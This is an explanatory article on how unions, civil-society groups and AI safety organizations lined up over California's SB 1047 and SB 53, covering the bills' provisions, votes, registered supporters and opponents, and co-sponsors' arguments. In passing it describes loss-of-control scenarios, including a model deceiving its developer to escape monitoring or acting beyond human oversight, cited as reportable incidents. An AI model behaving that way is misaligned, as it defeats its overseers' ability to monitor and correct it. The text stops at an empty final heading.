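# Unions, civil-society groups and AI safety organizations in the campaigns over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

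## The two bills and the groups that fought over them

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 were California bills that addressed the risk that the most capable artificial intelligence models could kill many people or cause very large damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The Legislature passed SB 53, a narrower successor, in September 2025, and Newsom signed it.

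Both bills drew support from safety groups, which work mainly on preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, and from present-harm groups, which work mainly on harm that AI already causes. The present-harm groups include labor unions and civil-rights, privacy, consumer and ethics organizations. Some of them campaigned for the bills alongside the safety groups, while others stayed out, asked for changes or objected. Business and technology associations made up most of the organized opposition.

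### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms include discrimination by automated hiring tools, surveillance at work, job loss and deepfakes. The digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) describes deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered recordings in which people appear, without their consent, to say or do things they never did. Students don't need a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) to harm a classmate by making and circulating a fake nude picture of her. California legislators were already working on such problems. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that reached Newsom at the end of the 2024 session, on subjects that included deepfake nudes, AI clones of celebrities and election tampering.

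Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The standard example is a model that gives someone expert help making a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own and its developer cannot stop it.

Many people worry about both the social harms of AI and its catastrophic risks. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which named manipulation, misinformation and deeper inequality as risks, along with a loss of control that might end in human extinction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators about to vote on the bill, opens with that passage.

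The distraction argument is that attention to AI catastrophe takes time, money or political will away from addressing present harms. On this view, a legislature can pass only so many AI laws in a year, so a bill about a hypothetical disaster uses up hearings and goodwill that could have gone to helping people AI is harming now.

### How a California bill moves, and how outside groups take sides

A bill needs a majority in both the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly. After a legislator introduces it, the Rules Committee of that house assigns it to one or more policy committees, which hold hearings and propose amendments. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which can place it on the "suspense file", a list of expensive bills that the committee later passes or blocks in one sitting. If the bill clears its committees, the full house votes,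 and the other house repeats the process. If the second house has changed the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto.

SB 53 went through all of these stages. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a page from a legislation-tracking service, lists seven favorable committee votes and two periods on a suspense file before the final floor votes. Most of the discussion happens in committee. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the California news organization's legislative database, lists a 55-minute hearing in the Assembly privacy committee and a 42-minute hearing in the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Senate's floor session on the bill in May took four minutes, and its final vote in August took two.

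A co-sponsor is an organization outside the Legislature that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it. LegiScan and similar services, however, use "sponsor" for the legislators who put their names to a bill, and Senate staff list the outside organizations under "source". The three co-sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a safety group; Encode Justice, a youth organization concerned with AI; and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project, another safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, while Encode Justice, by then also known as Encode, and Economic Security California Action remained co-sponsors.

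Other organizations can register a position by writing to a committee. Committee staff list their names at the end of the bill analysis under "support" or "opposition". "Support if amended" means that an organization will support the bill only if its author makes specific changes. "Oppose unless amended" means that an organization opposes the bill but will drop its opposition if the author makes the changes it requests.

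These lists are the best public evidence of who stood where, but they are rough. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the position of the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as oppose unless amended. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary for senators from the same week, listed all three simply under "opposition". The Assembly staff also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after amendments printed late the previous week. A name on a list therefore shows that an organization took a side on some version of the bill, perhaps an earlier one, but not how hard it campaigned.

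### SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page tracking SB 1047 under its formal name, lists ten amended versions between introduction and final passage. The version that the Assembly privacy committee considered in June 2024 would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division and started outside audits in 2028. The enrolled text, which both houses approved and sent to the governor, omits the division and sets an earlier date for audits. What follows describes the enrolled text.

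The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would stay in the statute and rise only with inflation. A model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, so the bill didn't cover a cheap model however much computing it used. In June 2024 the Assembly privacy committee's staff said the bill targeted models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

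The harm in question had its own term, "critical harm", with four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
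- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded nearly everything that present-harm groups work on. The harm from a fabricated nude picture, or from a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their race, would fall far below these thresholds. The bill did not weaken existing protections against such harms, since its duties added to those in other laws.

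Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to take three main steps. First, it would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse. Second, it would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its own control, but not copies that others had downloaded. Third, it would have had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

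Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This ban was the bill's strongest provision because it would have let a court examine the developer's judgment about risk. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The bill also required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance and gave the company 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

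The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The largest penalties were for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that used $100 million of computing power. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

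The whistleblower provisions barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. They also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The protections applied when an employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law.

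The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public cluster intended to give researchers and startups computing power for AI research. Officials could have chosen the consortium's 14 members from groups including labor organizations, ethicists and consumer advocates. Planning would have started only if a later budget funded it.

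### The first vote, the veto and the working group

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where the three committees voted 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. The full Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

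Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. According to a summary by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, he acknowledged that the problem was urgent but argued that regulation needed an empirical basis and room to adapt. An override would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there, and FastDemocracy lists no override vote.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about risks and safety tests, that the state set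 up a system for reporting dangerous incidents, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. It found "unclear but growing evidence" for some severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

The working group did not endorse any bill. Wiener's office and the co-sponsors claimed that SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law, and Assembly staff also described that as the bill's aim. The link was politically useful to supporters because they could present the new bill as the work of the governor's own experts.

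### SB 53's route to signature

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, well before the report appeared. The Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, but that vote was not on the final version. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, Assembly amendments later added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the part of SB 53 that contains the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

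The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12, 2025, by a vote of 59–7, according to LegiScan and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate staff analysis, written before the roll call was available, gives the count as 45–7. At least three members who had voted against SB 1047, Diane Dixon, Jacqui Irwin and Kate Sanchez, voted for SB 53. The Senate then concurred 29–8, on September 13 according to LegiScan. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

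### SB 53 as signed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its $100 million cost test. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

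SB 53 replaces SB 1047's term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislative staff shortened this to "more than 50 deaths" in their summaries, which leaves out the injured. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition has no catch-all for other grave harms, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

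A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The statute sets no minimum level of safety, so a company could meet the requirement with modest commitments if it covers the listed topics and follows those commitments.

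Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Examples include a loss of control that causes injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents to the office.

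Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under this part of the law, and only from large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, for offenses such as failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own framework. That is a small sum for a business with revenue above $500 million. However, the Attorney General can act before anyone is hurt, while SB 1047's largest penalties would have required harm or an imminent threat.

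The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. The California Legislature was more specific about CalCompute than it had been in 2024, giving three of the consortium's 14 seats to labor organizations and three to public-interest representatives such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The plan depends on funding, as it did in 2024.

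| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish transparency reports |
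| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
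| CalCompute | Plan due January 2026, if funded | Plan due January 2027, if funded |

Assembly staff called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", and the table supports this on most points. SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a company's decision to release a dangerous model, while SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they make that decision and to follow what they have published.

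The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). Its definitions may still change, because the state reviews each year who falls under the law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments for the review, to be submitted before June 1, 2026. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

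## Who registered support or opposition, and how the lists changed

Far more unions, community organizations and other groups concerned mainly with present harms registered support for SB 53 than for SB 1047. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters of SB 1047, only five of which were groups of this kind. The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 had 56 entries under "support". Three of them (Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice) are names for the same organization, which leaves 54 supporters. Of those, 26 were present-harm groups, counting child-safety and youth groups.

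Three other committee analyses cover the period in between. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) lists that bill's supporters as of April 2, 2024, and the same committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists supporters of the second bill as of April 8, 2025. The third is the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 53, published for a hearing on July 16, 2025.

| Type of supporter | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, April 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
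|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | 14 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 19 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Unions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Civil-rights, economic-justice and community groups | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Privacy, consumer and technology-accountability groups | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Child-safety, youth and education groups | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
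| Total, counting Encode once | 41 | 39 | 16 | 38 | 54 |

Committee staff don't sort supporters by type, so the rows here group organizations by their main work. Some could reasonably go in a different row. Encode, for example, campaigns on catastrophic risk as well as on issues that affect young people, and Gladstone AI is a company whose business is advising on AI risk. If Encode were counted as a safety group, the number of present-harm supporters would grow from four to 25 instead of from five to 26, so the pattern doesn't depend on how borderline cases like these are classified.

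The full lists for June 2024 and September 2025 were as follows.

| Type of supporter | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | AI Safety Student Team (Harvard), Apart Research, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Civic AI Security Program, FAR AI, The Future Society, Kira Center for AI Risks & Impacts, MIT AI Alignment, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Safe AI Future | AI Futures Project, AI Lab Watch, Apart Research, Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Center for AI Policy, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Existential Risk Observatory, Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Secure AI Future, Secure AI Project |
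| Companies and investors | AE Studio, Causative Labs, Depict.ai, Elicit, Enh Alpha, Fathom Radiant, General Agents, General Proximity, Gladstone AI, Higher Ground Labs, Lionheart Ventures, Loveable Labs, Momentum, Mythos Ventures, New Media Studio, Normative, Panoplia Laboratories, Paper Farms, White Space Marketing Group | Anthropic, Depict.ai, EarningsStream, Elicit, Eon Systems, Momentum, Scorecard, Trevi Digital Assets Fund |
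| Unions | SEIU California | California Federation of Labor Unions, District Council of Iron Workers, SEIU California |
| Civil-rights, economic-justice and community groups | Economic Security Project Action, Indivisible CA StateStrong, Latino Community Foundation | All Girls Allowed, Economic Security California Action, Indivisible California StateStrong, Rights4Girls, TechEquity Action |
| Privacy, consumer and technology-accountability groups | None | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Center for Digital Democracy, Oakland Privacy, Public Interest Privacy Center, Tech Oversight California, Transparency Coalition.ai |
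| Child-safety, youth and education groups | Encode Justice | Center for Youth and AI, Children's Advocacy Institute, Common Sense Media, Design It for Us, Encode, InnovateEDU, Mothers Against Media Addiction, NoSo November, Parents Television and Media Council, ParentsTogether Action, Young People's Alliance, Youth Power Project |
| Other or unclear | Chapman University, Denizen | AI for Animals, AI Policy Tracker, The Brandes Lab at NYU, Frontlines Foundation, The Signals Network, University of California |

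### SB 1047's supporters in 2024

In April 2024 Senate staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported SB 1047. The list at the end of their analysis includes many companies but only one labor organization, the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity. By June the Iron Workers were no longer listed, and the only union was SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union.

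Companies and investors made up about half of the supporters on both dates. Most were small, and none would have had immediate duties as a developer, because no model known at the time met the bill's threshold. The June analysis quotes a joint letter from "labs, startups, and other entities", including The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Joint letters may explain why so many little-known firms were on the list, since a company only has to add its name.

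Five of the April supporters were missing from the June list: the Iron Workers; the Future of Life Institute, a safety group; the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies; ForHumanity, which works on auditing AI systems; and the AI company Imbue. SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University had joined. It is more likely that some supporters wrote to the Senate committee but not the Assembly one than that they changed their minds. The two lists came from different committees in different houses, and the Iron Workers and the Future of Life Institute both went on to support SB 53.

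Two more organizations took a conditional position in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, registered as "support if amended".

Support kept changing after June. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists three later analyses, from the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 1, the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 5 and the Assembly floor staff on August 21. A blog post from the end of August, *What is California's SB-1047?*, names the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as a supporter, which would make it a rare business association on that side. The post also repeats the phrase "a host of tech companies and labor organizations". The phrase is weak evidence that more unions had signed on, because Senate staff had used it in April, when their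 list included only one union. The post is also unreliable on details, since it describes a five-member Board of Frontier Models, while the bill's final text provided for nine members.

The film and television performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also backed SB 1047, but neither is on the April or June list.

### Who came back for SB 53

Eleven of SB 1047's 39 listed supporters in June 2024, or 28 percent, were on SB 53's list in September 2025. This count assumes that Safe AI Future, which Senate staff listed in April 2025, and Secure AI Future, which Assembly staff listed in July, are the same organization. They probably are, but if not, the figure is 10 of 39, or 26 percent. Counting organizations on either the April or June 2024 list raises the share slightly, to 13 of 44, or 30 percent.

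Most of the lost supporters were companies. Only three of the 19 companies listed in June 2024 reappear on the SB 53 lists: Depict.ai, Elicit and Momentum. Four of the 13 safety groups do. None of the three SB 53 lists includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047.

Encode, Economic Security California Action, SEIU California and Indivisible's California network of local progressive groups all returned, leaving the Latino Community Foundation as the only one of the five present-harm groups that did not. This high rate is less impressive because Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both bills and so were very likely to return.

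Forty of SB 53's 54 supporters were new, with no registered position on either 2024 list. The other 14 were the 13 returning supporters and Oakland Privacy, which went from "support if amended" in June 2024 to full support by April 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also registered "support if amended" in 2024 but is on none of the SB 53 lists.

### How SB 53's list grew during 2025

SB 53 began with fewer supporters than SB 1047. In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16, none of them a union. The bill did not yet contain its transparency rules, so Oakland Privacy's early support doesn't show that the group had changed its view of the duties SB 1047 would have placed on developers. But the group was still listed as a supporter in September, after legislators had added those rules.

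By mid-July the list had 38 supporters. SEIU California and the Iron Workers had joined, along with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, and TechEquity Action, which works on the technology industry's effects on workers and tenants. The list also included the University of California.

Sixteen more organizations joined between July and September, and none left. Half were child-safety, youth or education groups, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Young People's Alliance. Three work on privacy or technology accountability, and Rights4Girls works against the sexual exploitation of girls. The other four were the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Future of Life Institute, the software company Scorecard and the frontier developer Anthropic. The number of present-harm groups rose from five in April to 13 in July and 26 in September.

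The summaries that staff wrote for legislators also changed. In June 2024, the Assembly summary named only one supporter besides the co-sponsors, The Future Society. In September 2025, the summary described "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups, and Anthropic". Many legislators read the first page of an analysis more closely than the last, so this description probably mattered more than any single name in the list at the end.

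### The organized opposition

Nine organizations opposed SB 1047 in April 2024. By June there were 21, of which 19 opposed the bill outright and two opposed it unless amended. SB 53 had no registered opponents in April 2025, six in July and nine in September.

All nine had also opposed SB 1047, assuming the "Business Software Association" on the 2025 list is the same group listed in 2024 as "BSA the Software Alliance".

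| Opponent of both bills | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Oppose |
| Insights Association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
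| Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | Oppose |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Oppose |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |

Twelve opponents of SB 1047 are not on the later list:

- *Technology, science and manufacturing:* the Software and Information Industry Association, California Life Sciences, and the California Manufacturers and Technology Association.
- *General business and legal groups:* the National Federation of Independent Business, the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses, and the Civil Justice Association of California.
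- *Other industries:* the Association of National Advertisers, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, the California Land Title Association, and the Flasher Barricade Association.
- *Individual firms:* Acclamation Insurance Management Services and Allied Managed Care.

The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the committee on behalf of a coalition that included land-title companies and suppliers of road barriers, which had no obvious stake in frontier models. Some of these groups probably joined out of general opposition to new business regulation.

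In 2024 the Chamber's coalition argued that SB 1047's requirements were vague and that some were technically infeasible. It objected to penalizing developers who failed to foresee how others would misuse their models, and argued that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

By September 2025, the Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they shared Wiener's goal and appreciated his recent amendments. Their remaining objections were more specific. They wanted the law to cover models based on the risk they posed, regardless of the developer's revenue. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error.

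One opponent of SB 53 applied the distraction argument to companies' resources rather than the Legislature's. In a letter quoted in the July 2025 analysis, the opponent complained that developers would spend time and money "preparing for hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms".

No union, civil-rights group, privacy group or consumer group registered opposition to either bill on any of the five lists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy came closest, with conditional support. Advocates focused on AI's present harms who thought SB 1047 was a mistake said so elsewhere or stayed silent. No frontier developer registered opposition under its own name on these lists either, although *What is California's SB-1047?* names OpenAI among SB 1047's opponents by late August 2024.

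### How much a name on a list can show

Each organization has one line in the lists, whatever its size or effort. The state labor federation, which represents many unions, and EarningsStream, a single company, each count as one supporter of SB 53.

Testifying takes more effort than sending a letter, but hearings leave little time for it. Sixty-two organizations had registered a position on SB 1047 by the time of the Assembly privacy committee's hearing, which lasted 55 minutes, including the legislators' own questions and comments. At such hearings, a few main witnesses usually present the arguments, and other speakers give only their name, organization and position. Most of the 62 organizations can't have done more than that at the hearing, if they attended at all.

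A position also applies to the whole bill, so it doesn't show disagreement about the parts. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 in April 2024 but praised its plan for CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but asked Wiener to limit private donations to the computing cluster, fearing that they would give large AI companies influence over it. Senate staff recorded this as plain support, although the institute was asking for a change, much like a "support if amended" group. The University of California's support for SB 53 is similarly ambiguous, because the bill called for putting CalCompute inside the university if possible, and the list doesn't show whether the university also cared about the safety rules.

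Old positions can stay on a list after the bill has changed. All 40 entries on SB 53's July list were still there in September. By then legislators had removed the requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Every supporter may have accepted these changes, or, as Assembly staff warned, some may not yet have had time to respond.

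A missing name is even harder to interpret. The Iron Workers were on the list for SB 1047 in April 2024, absent that June, absent from SB 53's first list and back by July 2025, yet none of the analyses records an objection from them. A small organization may have only one or two staff members following dozens of bills, and they may not think another letter is worth their time when a bill seems likely to pass. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could have been absent in 2025 because it objected to SB 53, was satisfied with it or had more urgent work, and the lists don't show which.

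## The co-sponsors' case for a joint campaign

In press releases and interviews, the co-sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 argued for working together mainly on the grounds that a few large AI companies had too much power and too little oversight.

### Who the co-sponsors were

KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* (August 2024) describes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the center received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to effective altruism. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and some of them regard human extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

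Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, presented SB 53 as a way for the public to see how developers keep their systems secure.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, and by October 2025 it had three full-time employees. It campaigned in 2024 for "safe and equitable AI", a slogan that covers both present harms and catastrophe. In 2025 it also fought a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which would have stopped laws on deepfakes as well as catastrophic risk. Encode AI (2025) counted more than 150 organizations and 850 parents behind the five open letters it organized against the proposal. Nathan Calvin, who spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund when Wiener introduced SB 1047, joined Encode in 2024 and became its general counsel.

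Economic Security California Action is the California branch of Economic Security Project Action. The wider organization is best known for promoting guaranteed income (regular cash payments with no conditions attached). Its main interest in AI was who owns the technology and who profits from it.

Apart from the Open Philanthropy grants, the co-sponsors' funding is hard to trace from their public statements on the bills. Encode and OpenAI later had a dispute over Encode's donors.

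### The same companies, and rules that could serve both causes

*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the February 2024 announcement of SB 1047 from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, as saying that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market. The campaign's website used almost the same words in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which explains that the bill's duties would fall on a "small handful of companies". Olle saw the small number as a sign of concentrated power. It was also reassuring to the safety groups, because the law would leave nearly every startup alone.

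Supporters treated the technology industry's handling of present harms as evidence of how it would handle future ones. They told KQED that opponents wanted Californians to trust Silicon Valley to regulate itself, although it had failed to do so on data privacy and online hate speech. On this reasoning, if companies neglected their users' privacy when they had little reason to protect it, the state shouldn't rely on their voluntary promises about biological weapons.

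The two sets of companies only partly overlap, though. Some present harms come from frontier developers, whose models can produce deepfakes or misinformation. Others come from employers that buy hiring software, or from small firms that make apps for creating fake nudes. Neither bill included any duties for those employers or small firms.

The co-sponsors also argued that disclosure and whistleblower protection are useful whatever kind of harm a person worries about. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who endorsed SB 53, said that people could disagree about much of AI policy and still accept reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers. A survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) supports his view. Respondents worried most about privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity, and large majorities supported both whistleblower protection and help for workers at risk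 of losing their jobs to AI. The survey came out in October 2025, too late to influence either bill.

SB 53 offered less legal benefit to people concerned with present harms than the argument implies, because its disclosure and whistleblower rules are about catastrophic risk. An employee who discovered that a model rejected Black job applicants would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Groups concerned with present harms could still expect some indirect benefit, since a company that has to explain one kind of testing in public is easier to question about another.

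### No need to believe in extinction

Calvin told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. He gave more ordinary examples of catastrophe, such as a model helping hackers or a foreign state shut down critical infrastructure, or helping someone design a biological weapon. Hendrycks similarly described the bill as a national security measure.

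The campaign chose endorsements that fit this case. The launch announcement quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense. Shanahan said the bill dealt with near-term risks, and Weber worried about adversaries stealing a powerful model. Neither mentioned machines escaping human control. A union member or a tenants' organizer could fear a blackout or an epidemic without having a view on whether AI will become smarter than people.

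This described the bill accurately, because three of the four harms the bill defined could occur without a model acting on its own. But it was no answer to critics who thought AI-enabled weapons were also too speculative to legislate about. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, a former Google executive, called such risks "purely hypothetical" and said he would rather see rules against deepfake pornography made without consent.

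Wiener answered such objections by pointing to other California bills on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Goldman. His office had conceded at the launch that SB 1047 would not address all of AI's harms. The co-sponsors therefore only had to show that the bill was compatible with efforts to solve present harms, though critics who made the distraction argument disputed that it was.

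### Why an economic-justice group cared about CalCompute

CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, gave Economic Security California Action its own reason to campaign for the bills. Training a large AI model takes enormous computing power, and a few companies own most of the suitable equipment. A university or nonprofit without its own equipment has to rent from them, on their terms, or do without. A public cluster would give such institutions an alternative.

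Olle's statement at the launch of SB 1047 was mostly about the proposed public cloud. She hoped it would lead to advances in health care, technology and disaster response, and she didn't mention catastrophe. Wiener's office said the cluster would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in building large AI systems, which would bring those systems closer to the needs of Californians. The bill as introduced had another provision aimed at market power, which required cloud-computing companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and not to discriminate between customers.

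Safety advocates also endorsed CalCompute. In the same announcement, Calvin praised the bill for addressing AI's most severe risks and for making the technology accessible to academic researchers and startups. The cluster was planned partly for research on the safe deployment of large models, so safety groups could see it as part of their agenda.

Olle gradually put more weight on safety. In September 2024 she called for guardrails on new AI "before someone gets hurt". In July 2025 she welcomed the safety and transparency rules added to SB 53 and then described the computing cluster, CalCompute, as a "public option", a phrase Americans know from debates over government-run health insurance. But when Newsom signed the bill, her organization, Economic Security California Action, still mentioned wider access to computing power before the safety requirements in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53*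 (2025).

No one can know whether the group would have co-sponsored either bill without CalCompute. The safety groups gave up very little by including the cluster, since both bills called only for a plan and neither paid for the machines.

### The polls

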